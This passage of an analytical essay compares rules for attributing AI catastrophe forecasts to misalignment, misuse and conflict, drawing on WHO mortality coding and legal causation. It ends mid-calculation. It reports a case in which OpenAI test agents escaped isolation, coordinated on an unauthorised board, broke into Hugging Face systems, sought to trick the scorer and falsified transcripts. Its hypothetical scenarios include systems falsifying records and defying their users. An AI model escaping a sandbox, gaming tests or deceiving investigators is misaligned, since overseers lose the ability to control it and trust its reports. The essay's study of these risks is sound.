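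The most workable convention for AI is to date each route from its first act, such as the theft, the first shot, or the first thing the system does against its users' wishes. Investigators can often find such acts in logs and witness statements, but they may never learn when an aim formed inside a trained model. However, a table based on this convention can fail to show that a product was dangerous. If the system in story (a) would have turned on almost anyone who gave it access to a power grid, the gang just happened to be first. Counting the blackout under misuse would then direct attention to thieves when the bigger problem was the developer's training methods.

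### How far back to go

Part 2 of the certificate for story (d) lists the developer's shortened safety tests. If longer tests would have exposed the system's aims, there is good reason to include the shortened tests in the chain. An investigator who asks why they were shortened may find that a competitor was about to release a similar system and that investors in both companies wanted faster sales. None of these causes obviously started the chain.

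Mortality coders don't have to decide how far back to trace a chain of causes, because WHO tells them to stop at certain conditions, such as most cancers. They therefore count a death from lung cancer due to smoking as a cancer death. Researchers can't tell from the underlying causes alone how many people smoking killed, so they have to estimate the number by other means.

For AI, the obvious convention is to trace the chain back to the earliest event that is itself a case of misuse, conflict or misalignment. Commercial pressure then stays in Part 2, however much it contributed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have reason to object, because competition between developers would never appear in the totals.

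Making competition a fourth route would cause the opposite problem. If competition caused every misaligned system in the running example, it would be the first cause in all 7 points that involve misalignment, and the figure for misalignment would fall to zero. A government that relied on the table might conclude that alignment research would not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The definition of conflict is also difficult to apply, because it covers hostile rivalry between groups as well as states. Two firms competing for customers are not hostile in the relevant sense, but they might be if their governments treat the firms' models as weapons. A forecaster could exclude ordinary competition by requiring that at least one side threaten to use force, but this would also exclude an arms race in which neither side made a threat until the end.

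### Two chains that meet

Each joint story in the running example is a single chain, but independent chains could also combine. Suppose a terrorist group uses an obedient AI system to start an epidemic. A misaligned system that manages vaccine factories has been falsifying quality records for a year to raise its output figures, and the vaccines do not work. Neither event caused the other, and it takes both to kill a tenth of humanity. This disaster belongs in the same cell as story (a), misalignment with misuse, but it has two starting points.

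WHO's coders would take whichever chain the certifier mentioned first. That is tolerable for millions of deaths certified by doctors with no stake in the order, though it can still bias the totals if doctors share a habit of listing one kind of condition first. It works less well for a few large disasters, because the certifier's job would probably influence the order. A counter-terrorism agency would probably begin with the terrorists, and a regulator of AI companies with the factories. If 1 of the 2 points in that cell had this form, the figures would be either 4 for misuse and 2 for misalignment, or 3 for each, depending on who wrote the certificate.

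Investigators could agree to select the chain that started earliest. They would then reach the same answer whatever order they wrote the chains down in, but the rule would favor slow causes over sudden ones. Here it would select the factories only because the falsification took a year. Selecting the more important chain would require a measure of importance, and it is hard to see what that could be when neither chain would have been enough without the other.

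The remaining option is a separate line for independent chains, like the code that ICD-10 coders use for cancers at several independent sites. The running example would then read misalignment 2, misuse 3, conflict 4 and independent chains 1. The three route figures would no longer add up to the total, and a reader who wants to know about misuse would have to look in two places. These drawbacks seem acceptable if they avoid an arbitrary choice, as long as the forecaster also says which routes the separate line includes.

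### No agreed list of accepted links

AI investigators have no counterpart to WHO's list of accepted and rejected links, and drawing one up would be harder than it sounds.

The medical list is useful partly because it rules out many links that are impossible or very unlikely. A similar list for the three AI routes would rule out almost nothing, because each route could plausibly lead to either of the others. The stories in the running example contain four of the six possible links, and the other two would occur if a misaligned system recruited a malicious helper or provoked a war.

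Ruling links out of any list would be a policy choice, and that choice would largely determine the results. Suppose investigators treated misuse as WHO treats suicide, and never accepted it as due to anything else, on the ground that people are responsible for what they do deliberately. In story (d), the coder could no longer trace the faction's attack back to the war, so the disaster would count under misuse. With each route dated from its first act, the totals in the running example would be misalignment 2, misuse 6 and conflict 2. If investigators instead applied this rule to misalignment, the totals would again be misalignment 7, misuse 2 and conflict 1.

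Forecasters could agree on the starting cause by letting one body publish and revise a list, as WHO does for causes of death. Their figures would then be comparable, but they would depend on that body's view of responsibility, and a revision could change the totals as sharply as ICD-10 changed the count of pneumonia deaths. The body would also have much less evidence than WHO, which can draw on epidemiology as well as medical opinion, because there is no series of AI catastrophes to study.

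### The attack on Hugging Face

The investigation of a real incident, though one far short of a catastrophe, shows how the rule works in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet. They escaped that isolation, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

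OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. On 26 August, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

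OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks in the test, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew agents away from their own tasks and came from other agents. The evidence on impossible tasks is good. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But a confluence has no obvious first event, and an investigator would still have to put the causes in order on a certificate.

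| Part and line | Entry | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a) | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July |
| 1 (b) | Agents look for ways to cheat on the test | From 8 July |
| 1 (c) | Training rewards models for going outside the bounds of their tasks | By May |
| 2 | OpenAI turns off some safeguards in order to measure the models' full abilities | Before the test |
| 2 | The test includes impossible tasks | Before the test |
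| 2 | Staff allow a test to continue after an alert | 27 June |

The entry on line (c) comes from OpenAI's review of its own training records. Faults in some training tasks kept models from completing them as intended, and models earned rewards for unintended workarounds. This behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI also recorded agents communicating through an improvised message board in May, about two months before the attack. This is the latent defect in the running example, and the records provide some evidence of its date.

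The choice of dating convention makes no difference here, because only one of the three routes, misalignment, was involved. OpenAI's staff did not use the agents to harm Hugging Face, and there was no war. The agents had instructions to use one specified weakness in a test program, and Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope but joined it anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

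It is harder to decide how to treat the mistakes of OpenAI's staff. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, staff took a compromised internal service offline, and testing resumed two days later.

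Operator error of this kind fits none of the three routes. Nobody meant to cause harm, so it is not misuse, and a lapse by staff is not an aim of an AI system. The label "accidental attack", which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses in the title of *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, does not fit the scheme either.

Death statistics have a category for harm that people cause while trying to help. In one WHO example, a patient takes too much paracetamol for a migraine-type headache and dies of liver failure, and the coder selects the reaction to the treatment instead of the headache. An investigator could add a similar category for errors by developers and operators, but its effect would depend on which errors it covered. The decision on 27 June came after the models had learned to go out of bounds, so it would remain a contributing cause. The faulty training tasks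 came before that, so if they counted as operator error, they would replace misalignment as the start of the chain.

A category that broad would include most of misalignment, since investigators can trace almost any unintended aim to something that developers did or failed to do in training. It would be better to limit operator error to decisions about testing and using a system after it has acquired the aims in question. One drawback is that the table would then record a developer's mistakes in training as a property of the system. The boundary would also not always be clear, because training can continue while people are already testing or using a model.

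### When the developer supplies the evidence

The public account of the agents' motives changed within a month. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have considered this cheating. OpenAI's August report still describes them as looking for solutions, but treats this as cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, and that many were already convinced their own tasks were impossible.

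If misalignment has to be knowing, as Shah and colleagues require, the classification depends on whether agents knew they were out of bounds. Someone who filled in a certificate from the July account could reasonably have called the attack a mistake. The August evidence that agents did know makes misalignment the better description.

OpenAI controlled much of that evidence. It set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, provided the records and could remove non-public information from the published findings. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model involved, and they could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not search it themselves. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They say that in some drafting and redaction decisions they were influenced by concern about discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators,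 but they stand by their conclusions.

The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked. Whether the chain began with a latent defect or with operator error depends on both, and the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of them. That account is fairly credible where it counts against the company, as when OpenAI says that its training rewarded the behaviour. Its description of the causes as a rare confluence is more convenient for OpenAI, so it deserves more caution until someone independent has checked it.

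Independence would not remove every difficulty. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, and they made errors that the researchers sometimes did not notice for a while. The original agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. The researchers thought they were unlikely to have missed larger deception but could not exclude it.

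A disaster certificate should therefore name the source of each entry. WHO's instructions offer a precedent. When a coroner certifies a death, the certificate should state the medical evidence supplied to the coroner as well as any legal findings. If an entry rests only on the developer's word, the attribution should be provisional. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants to go further and have outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

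After a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, some of the records and the people who understood them might be gone. WHO has a method for deaths that no doctor certified, called the *verbal autopsy*. An interviewer asks relatives or carers about the symptoms and circumstances, and a cause is assigned from their answers. An investigator could question surviving engineers and officials in much the same way. After human extinction, nobody would be left to answer questions or fill in a certificate. For extinction, the rule can therefore only sort imagined scenarios, in which the first event is whatever the person imagining them puts first.

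## Choosing by the last step or a fixed order of priority

Investigators may know what happened last even when they can't establish which event came first. The *last-step rule* counts each catastrophe under the route that directly produced the harm. Like the rule for death certificates, it is exclusive, but it selects the last step in the chain of events rather than the first.

In stories (a), (b) and (d), an AI system pursuing its own aims keeps the grids down, fires the weapons or spreads the disease, so all three count under misalignment. In story (c), a nuclear war causes the deaths, so that story counts under conflict. With the single-route cases added, the totals are 7 for misalignment, 1 for misuse and 2 for conflict. Choosing the earliest first act gave 2 for misalignment, 4 for misuse and 4 for conflict. Misuse now gets only the point for misuse alone, because something else follows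 it in every joint story.

The last-step rule avoids most of the arguments about dates. Under this rule, it doesn't matter whether the system in story (a) acquired its aims in training or inside the power grid, or how long the two states in story (b) had been enemies. The rule also draws attention to a remedy, since a reliable way of shutting the system down might have stopped (a), (b) and (d), whoever had switched it on. But like a table of terminal causes, it leaves out whatever made the final cause possible.

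The last step can also be hard to identify when a disaster takes months. Suppose neighbouring states start fighting over food and fuel during the blackout in story (a), and the fighting kills more people than the cold and hunger do. If the war counts as the last step, 2 points move from misalignment to conflict, and the totals become misalignment 5, misuse 1 and conflict 4. A forecaster would have to say in advance whether "the last step" means the last route to become active or the one that killed the most people.

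### Tracing the harm back to a human decision

Lawyers also have to decide how far back to trace a harm, and they often stop at a deliberate human act. They call a cause close enough to create liability a "proximate cause". Some forecasting questions borrow this term, but a proximate cause need not be the last event.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave an influential account of this practice in *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959. They argued that people who trace an outcome back through several causes very often stop at a voluntary act intended to bring it about. They say that people regard such an act as "a limit and also as still the cause" (quoted in Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Causality and Rights*, 1987). The same idea limits the liability of anyone who acted earlier. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in *Regina v Kennedy (No 2)*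 (2007, summarised by the Inner Temple Library) that a drug supplier is not guilty of manslaughter if a fully informed adult freely injects the drug and dies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation in the Law* lists the conditions under which a later human act breaks the chain of causation in English and American law. The later person must be a responsible agent who acts voluntarily, without coercion, and for motives that the earlier person did not supply. They must also be seriously at fault, which usually means they intended the harm, though recklessness is sometimes enough.

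An investigator who applied this doctrine to the running example would move three stories to misuse:

- In (a), the system is not a human agent, so the investigator goes back past its disobedience to the gang's decision to attack the grids.
- In (c), the government's retaliation is deliberate, but the terrorists deceived the government and gave it its motive. The investigator therefore continues back to the terrorists.
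- In (d), the war gave the faction an enemy, but the faction chose to attack civilians in defiance of its commanders, so the investigator stops there and does not go back to the war.

Story (b) is less clear. The losing state was reckless to hand its weapons to a system its own engineers distrusted, but it did not want the result, and the threat of defeat may have left it little choice. If the handover qualifies as a free and deliberate act, the story is classified under conflict, because a state's military use of AI in war counts as conflict here. Otherwise, it remains under misalignment.

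The answers also depend on how closely the result must match the intention. Hart and Honoré wrote of an act intended to bring about what actually happened, in the way it happened. Read strictly, this excludes the gang, which wanted a ransom, and the faction, which wanted to kill enemy civilians, not people all over the world. Only story (c) would then be reclassified as misuse, and only if the terrorists wanted a war.

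| How the investigator chooses | Misalignment | Misuse | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Last deliberate act meant to do serious harm, with (b) left under misalignment | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Last deliberate act meant to produce this particular outcome | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Lawyers have not yet settled whether an AI system's own behaviour can break the chain of causation. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, discusses causation in *AI and the Law* (2025). According to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, the Commission notes that defendants might argue that an output nobody predicted was an intervening cause. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* calls this a novel question. If courts accepted the argument, the gang in story (a) could use it, and the story would count as misalignment again.

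A legal argument on the other side is that an existing weakness does not break the chain of causation, however unusual it is. An attacker is therefore responsible for the death of a victim with an abnormally thin skull. If the system had its hidden aims before the gang stole it, those aims look more like the thin skull than like a later intervention. The comparison is imperfect because the thin-skull rule concerns the victim's condition, while the system is the attacker's tool.

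An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports two criticisms of Hart and Honoré's approach. The first is that standards suited to explaining an event may not be suited to assigning responsibility for it. This matters less to a forecaster, who is not deciding whom to punish. The second is that the standards are too vague to settle controversial cases. This is a serious problem for a forecaster, because misuse gets either 2 or 6 in the table above depending on how strictly the investigator reads one phrase.

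Honoré argued for the limit partly because people need to be able to regard their successes and failures as their own. Without it, a student's exam result would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctor who made it possible. This reason does not apply to forecasts, because assigning probabilities does not involve giving anyone credit.

Thomson thinks Hart and Honoré described when people will *say* that one thing caused another, and did not find a distinction in nature between causes and mere conditions. She doubts that any outcome has only one cause. If Smith shoots Jones, for example, the shot, the bullet lodging in Jones's side and the haemorrhage may all have caused the death. But what people say still matters to anyone who collects forecasts. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on experimental psychology to argue that people select causes by the two principles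 Hart and Honoré identified, abnormality and choice. Forecasters given no attribution rule may therefore favour misuse in joint cases without noticing.

### Ranking the routes in advance

Under a *priority rule*, the forecaster ranks the three routes, then counts every joint catastrophe under the highest-ranked route that contributed to it, regardless of the order of events.

| Order of priority | Misalignment | Misuse | Conflict |
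|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, misuse, conflict | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Misuse, misalignment, conflict | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Conflict, misuse, misalignment | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In the first row, misalignment is assigned all 7 points to which it contributed. Misuse gets the point for misuse alone and the point for story (c), which doesn't involve misalignment. Conflict gets only the wars that involve neither misalignment nor misuse. In any order, the highest-priority route gets every case it contributed to, and the lowest gets only the cases in which it acted alone. A forecaster can therefore report anything from 2 to 7 points for misalignment just by changing the order.

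The first two rows match the two versions of the legal doctrine, and the last-step totals equal those from a priority rule that ranks misalignment first, conflict second and misuse third. These matches depend on the order of events in the stories. Suppose that in 1 of the 2 points for misalignment with misuse, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person, who then releases a pathogen. The last-step rule would count that point under misuse, so misalignment would fall to 6 and misuse would rise to 2. The totals under a priority rule would stay the same.

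### The would-be dictator

In a comment on Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger counts a would-be dictator's failure to align his AI system as an accident, which amounts to a partial priority rule that ranks misalignment above misuse. He accepts that the case also has features of misuse. But he argues that if the person is completely unable to get what they wanted from the AI, it doesn't matter what that was, and the disaster will look basically the same as other accidents.

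His reason is persuasive for the dictator, but it doesn't cover every joint case. In story (d), the faction infects enemy civilians, as it intended, before it loses control of the system. In story (a), the gang's plan gets the system into the power grids. The reason supports attributing a catastrophe to misalignment only where the human plan failed from the start, so a forecaster who applied it case by case would need to judge how far each plan had succeeded. The dictator's ambition may also matter more than Bensinger allows, because a person who badly wants power might switch on a system that a more cautious developer would have left off.

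Krueger replied by asking whether "intend" meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. Elsewhere in the thread he wrote that a known side effect is not an accident. On that view, if a dictator knew that his system would probably escape his control, the result would not be an accident, and Bensinger's category would no longer fit.

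### TASRA's ordered questions

*TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI with a decision tree. The reader answers the questions in order and stops at the first answer that leads to a type of harm.

| Question | Answer | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
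| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | No | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Were they mainly state actors? | No | 5. Criminal weaponisation |
| Were they mainly state actors? | Yes | 6. State weaponisation |

If one company built the system in story (a) and expected it to change society for the better, the answer is Type 3, worse than expected. If the company also knew of a substantial risk and went ahead anyway, the answer is Type 4. The gang does not affect the answer, because every question is about the creators. If the same questions were asked about the gang, which meant to do harm and was not working for a state, the answer would be Type 5.

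Story (d) can be classified under at least three types. Its developer shortened safety tests to keep up with competitors, which makes it Type 4 if the developer knew how dangerous that was. If the army had built the system itself as a weapon, the creators would be state actors who intended harm, and the story would be Type 6. If the questions are about the users, it is Type 5, because the faction was defying its government.

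Critch and Russell probably meant to include users in some cases. In their examples of criminal weaponisation, someone adapts a delivery-drone algorithm to carry explosives or alters a therapy algorithm to cause psychological trauma. The original creators could be blameless in both. But the questions give no rule for when to switch from creators to users, so two people could follow the tree carefully and classify story (a) differently.

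The tree also has no question about whether the AI obeyed. Once someone has intended harm, the only remaining question is whether that person worked for a state. If users count, the tree therefore gives misuse priority over misalignment, the reverse of Bensinger's order.

The order of the questions can change how a disaster is classified, even when everyone agrees about the facts. In the "production web", one of Critch and Russell's own stories, many companies automate themselves and trade with one another until they are using up the land, water and oxygen that people need. The companies' objectives turn out to be misaligned with human survival, but Critch and Russell put the story under Type 1 because no single group created the technology. Similarly, if many unconnected developers had built the system in story (a), the disaster would be Type 1 before anyone asked about intent. If the first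 question were whether any user meant to do harm, the same disaster would be Type 5.

Critch and Russell modelled the tree on the fault trees that safety engineers use to make sure they have covered every possible failure. They did not design it for dividing up probabilities, and they say that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. Asking about diffuse responsibility first works well for that purpose because it brings out disasters that have no obvious culprit. It would be less useful to a forecaster, because a disaster with many creators and one malicious user would add nothing to the figure for criminal use.

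### WHO's instruction on COVID-19

Health statisticians adopted a limited priority rule early in the COVID-19 pandemic. WHO's technical note *Medical certification, ICD mortality coding, and reporting mortality associated with COVID-19* (June 2020) tells coders not to treat COVID-19 as due to anything else. In one example, a death certificate lists acute respiratory distress syndrome, due to COVID-19, due to HIV disease of five years' duration. HIV is on the lowest line, but the instruction rules it out as a cause of COVID-19, so the coder selects COVID-19 as the underlying cause of death.

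WHO based the instruction on its rules for influenza and other emerging diseases, and justified it by citing the "intense public health requirements for data". A forecaster who ranks misalignment first could state the purpose of that choice just as openly.

Coders did not always select COVID-19 as the underlying cause, however. If a patient with the disease died of injuries from a car crash, they selected the crash. If a patient died of a heart attack and the doctor judged that COVID-19 had not caused it, they selected the heart attack. When COVID-19 complicated a pregnancy and the woman died, coders selected a code for viral diseases complicating pregnancy and kept COVID-19 as an additional code.

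The instruction therefore prevented coders from tracing a chain back past COVID-19, but it did not require them to choose COVID-19 over an unrelated chain. The equivalent instruction for misalignment, considered earlier, settles every joint story that involves misalignment, since each is a single chain. It would not settle the earlier example in which terrorists start an epidemic and a misaligned system has separately ruined the vaccines. A full priority rule would settle it, because applying the rule requires only a list of the routes that contributed.

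WHO also took steps to limit what the rule could hide. It asked countries to report each week how many certificates mentioned COVID-19 anywhere, as well as how many listed it as the underlying cause. It recommended checking certificates by hand, especially those that mentioned COVID-19 but listed a different underlying cause. The note was to expire after two years unless WHO updated it, which gave officials a chance to reconsider the rule once the emergency had passed.

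### What a fixed order hides

A priority rule has advantages for forecasts. The three figures add up to the total, and people who agree about which routes contributed will always choose the same one. They don't need to reconstruct the order of events, which is especially helpful for imagined disasters and for extinction.

Forecasters who use a fixed order of priority still have to agree on what counts as contributing. Suppose that an army's AI systems fight a war exactly as ordered, except for one that lies in its supply reports and slightly prolongs the fighting. If that makes misalignment a contributor, a rule that ranks misalignment first counts the whole war under misalignment. If small faults like this become common in advanced systems, such a rule could leave almost nothing under the other two routes. Forecasters would need to set a minimum contribution for the top-ranked route, which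 would require some of the judgement that the rule was supposed to avoid.

The figures also don't show how much the routes overlap. A second forecaster might believe that joint catastrophes never happen, and give 7 points to misalignment alone, 2 to misuse alone and 1 to conflict alone. Under the order misalignment, misuse, conflict, her table would match the running example's, where six of the ten points are joint. A government reading either table would see 2 for misuse, although in the running example misuse contributes to 6 of the ten points.

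Changes in a lower-ranked figure are just as easy to misread. Suppose new evidence suggests that the system in story (c) would also have been misaligned and helped to start the war. The story would then involve all three routes, so misalignment would rise from 7 to 8 and misuse would fall from 2 to 1, even though the terrorists would be as likely to attack as before.

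## Counting every route that contributed

To show the overlap between routes, a forecaster can count one catastrophe under several of them. An *any-mention count* of a route includes every catastrophe to which that route contributed. The name comes from mortality statistics, where researchers count every death certificate that mentions a disease on any line. The forecaster doesn't have to work out which event came first or last, or which mattered most.

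| Route | Alone | With one other route | With both others | Any mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Misuse | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Conflict | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sum | 4 | 8 | 6 | 18 |

In the running example, the three any-mention figures add up to 18, although the forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at only 10%. The 4 points that involve two routes appear in two rows each, so they add 8 to the sum. The 2 points that involve all three routes add 6.

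### Why the sum exceeds the total

The size of the excess follows from a simple identity. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of a catastrophe with exactly one, two and three routes. Then:

total probability = p₁ + p₂ + p₃

sum of the route figures = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃

mean number of routes per catastrophe = (p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃) ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)

Multiplying the first line by the third gives the second, so:

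**sum of the route figures = total probability × mean number of routes per catastrophe**

In the running example, the mean is (4 + 8 + 6) ÷ 10 = 1.8, and 10 × 1.8 = 18. The identity holds for any number of routes, whether or not one route makes another more likely.

Readers can check how a forecaster counted joint catastrophes by adding up the published figures for each route. If the sum is more than the stated total, she probably used an any-mention count, and dividing the sum by the total gives her mean number of routes per catastrophe. If the sum equals the total, she either counted each catastrophe only once or believes that joint catastrophes never happen.

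The mean does not show how many catastrophes are joint. In the running example, the excess of 8 points could come from 8 points of joint catastrophes with two routes each, or from 4 points with three routes each. The true figure is 6 points.

The mean also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the routes. Suppose she splits conflict into open war and hostile rivalry, and both contribute to all 5 points that involve conflict. The sum rises to 23 and the mean to 2.3, although she expects the same events.

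### Any-mention counts of Australian deaths

An any-mention count differs most from a single-cause count for conditions that often contribute to deaths but rarely start the chain of events that leads to them. *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes* (Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues, 2022) measured these differences across the 1.77 million deaths registered in Australia from 2006 to 2017. The study sorted the conditions on the death certificates into 136 groups and compared each group's death rate by underlying cause with its rate by any mention, adjusting both for age.

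The 160,904 deaths in 2017 had 539,841 recorded causes, a mean of 3.4 per death. Of these deaths, 18.7% had a single cause and 24.4% had more than four. Counting each death under every recorded cause would therefore give a total more than three times the number of people who died.

Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, was the underlying cause of 12.3% of deaths in 2015–17 but appeared on 22.7% of death certificates. The rate of deaths that mentioned hypertension (high blood pressure) was 35.5 times the rate of deaths for which coders selected it as the underlying cause. This ratio was 3.5 for diabetes and 1.0 for pancreatic cancer, which is almost always the underlying cause when it appears on a certificate.

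A forecaster can calculate this ratio for AI routes. If she dates each route from its first act, misalignment starts the chain in 2 points and contributes to 7, so its ratio is 3.5. The ratio is 1.5 for misuse and 1.25 for conflict. A high ratio means that a table of first causes leaves out most of a route's involvement. But the ratio depends on when she dates the route's start. If she dates misalignment from training, it starts the chain in all 7 points and its ratio falls to 1.

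Bishop and colleagues also tried a weighted count, which assigns half of each death to the underlying cause and divides the other half among the contributing conditions in Part 2 of the certificate. The table shows how several causes ranked in 2015–17 under each method.

| Cause | Underlying cause | Any mention | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 12 | 5 |
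| Diabetes | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Suicide | 9 | Below 20 | 19 |
| Pneumonia | 13 | 6 | 14 |
| Renal failure | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Hypertension | Below 20 | 4 | 10 |

Heart disease, dementia and stroke were the top three causes under all three methods, so the choice of method matters much less for some causes than for others. Hypertension, which is treatable, came fourth by any mention but was not among the top 20 underlying causes. A health ministry that looked only at underlying causes could easily overlook it.

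A weakness of the any-mention count is that it counts a late complication as much as the disease that led to it. Pneumonia rises to sixth place in this count largely because it is a common complication of other diseases. It falls back to fourteenth in the weighted count, which leaves out consequences of the underlying cause. An any-mention count of AI catastrophes would have the same weakness unless the forecaster set a minimum contribution, as she would also have to under a priority rule.

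More thorough records can also raise an any-mention count even when the events have not changed. Among deaths certified by Australian coroners, the mean number of causes rose from 2.7 in 2006 to 3.8 in 2017. Bishop and colleagues attribute the rise partly to increases in suicides, falls and accidental poisonings, and partly to administrative changes that gave researchers better data. Similarly, investigators who examined an AI system's training records might find signs of misalignment that a quicker inquiry would miss.

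Bishop and colleagues conclude that any-mention counts are useful for judging the extent of a cause's role but highly misleading as measures of mortality. The same seems true for AI routes. It is clear and useful to say that misalignment contributes to 7 of the 10 points, but other routes can contribute to those 7 as well, so they are not limited to the remaining 3.

### Adding up overlapping figures

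Many readers will add the route figures anyway, especially if the forecaster does not publish a total. In the running example they would get 18%, which is 8 points too high. The mistake is hard to notice because 18% is a valid probability. If the forecaster had put the total at 60%, with the same mix of routes, the sum would have been 108%, which is obviously wrong.

Readers can easily make the same mistake with American figures for overdose deaths. *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (Garnett and Miniño, 2026), the official NCHS report, identifies overdose deaths by their underlying cause and counts each one under every drug mentioned on the death certificate. A death from fentanyl and cocaine together therefore appears under both synthetic opioids and cocaine.

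| Drug category | Deaths in 2023 | Deaths in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic opioids other than methadone | 72,776 | 47,735 |
| Psychostimulants such as methamphetamine | 34,855 | 28,722 |
| Cocaine | 29,449 | 21,945 |
| Natural and semisynthetic opioids | 10,112 | 7,989 |
| Methadone | 3,355 | 3,229 |
| Heroin | 3,984 | 2,743 |
| Sum of the categories | 154,531 | 112,363 |
| Actual overdose deaths | 105,007 | 79,384 |

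The sum for 2024 is about 42% higher than the number of people who died. The actual overlap is larger, because some overdose deaths involve none of the six categories and 4% of death certificates do not name a specific drug.

Because the categories overlap, adding up their changes over time also overstates the total change. Overdose deaths fell by 25,623 between the two years, but the falls in the six categories add up to 42,168. If a separate agency handled each drug and claimed the whole fall in its category, together they would claim over 16,000 more averted deaths than the actual fall. AI developers and governments could overstate their combined progress in the same way if each reported how far it had reduced one route.

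Garnett and Miniño count 54,045 deaths in 2024 that involved any opioid. The four opioid categories in the table add up to 61,696 because, as they warn, a death may fall into more than one category. They can count each death once because the original records show which drugs occurred together. A forecaster can likewise state the probability of a catastrophe from any route without calculating it from the separate figures for each route.

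### Treating the routes as independent

A reader who knows that the routes can overlap might try to correct for it by assuming that they are statistically independent, so that the occurrence of one tells you nothing about the others. The probability that none of the three leads to a catastrophe is then the product of the three separate probabilities of escape:

1 − (0.93 × 0.94 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

The answer, about 17%, is barely better than the 18% from simple addition. If misalignment and misuse were independent, they would overlap in only 0.07 × 0.06, or 0.42 of a percentage point. In the running example they overlap in 4 percentage points, nearly ten times as much. When misuse contributes to a catastrophe, misalignment also contributes 67% of the time (4 points out of 6), compared with the 7% that independence would imply.

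The difference arises because in each joint story one route creates the opportunity for another. Multiplying the separate probabilities is much better suited to unrelated hazards, such as an earthquake, a bank failure and a crop disease.

Routes can also make each other less likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a trade-off in which progress on alignment may make misalignment less likely but misuse more likely, so the two may coincide less often than independence would predict. The true total would then be closer to the simple sum, and the formula that assumes independence would give too low an answer instead of too high a one. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, so a forecaster can't settle it by choosing a convenient formula.

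In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), researchers mostly from the safety organisation SaferAI build a separate model for each scenario. They estimate how often someone starts a chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to the end, and how much harm it would do. They note that attempts to quantify *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often combine claims as if they were independent when that is doubtful. The same caution applies to anyone who combines their scenarios into one probability of catastrophe.

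Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, discuss one alternative, the *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables in which the probability of each one depends on the variables that influence it. For example, a network could assign misalignment a higher probability of causing harm during a war than in peacetime. Jackson and colleagues caution that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for them. With only three routes, the computing would be easy, but experts would still have to judge how much each route affects the others.

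### Correcting for the overlap

If a forecaster knows the true overlaps, she can calculate the total by *inclusion and exclusion*. She adds the any-mention figures, subtracts the overlap for each pair of routes, and adds back the cases that involve all three.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the three routes | 7 + 6 + 5 | 18 |
| Subtract the overlap for each pair | 18 − (4 + 3 + 3) | 8 |
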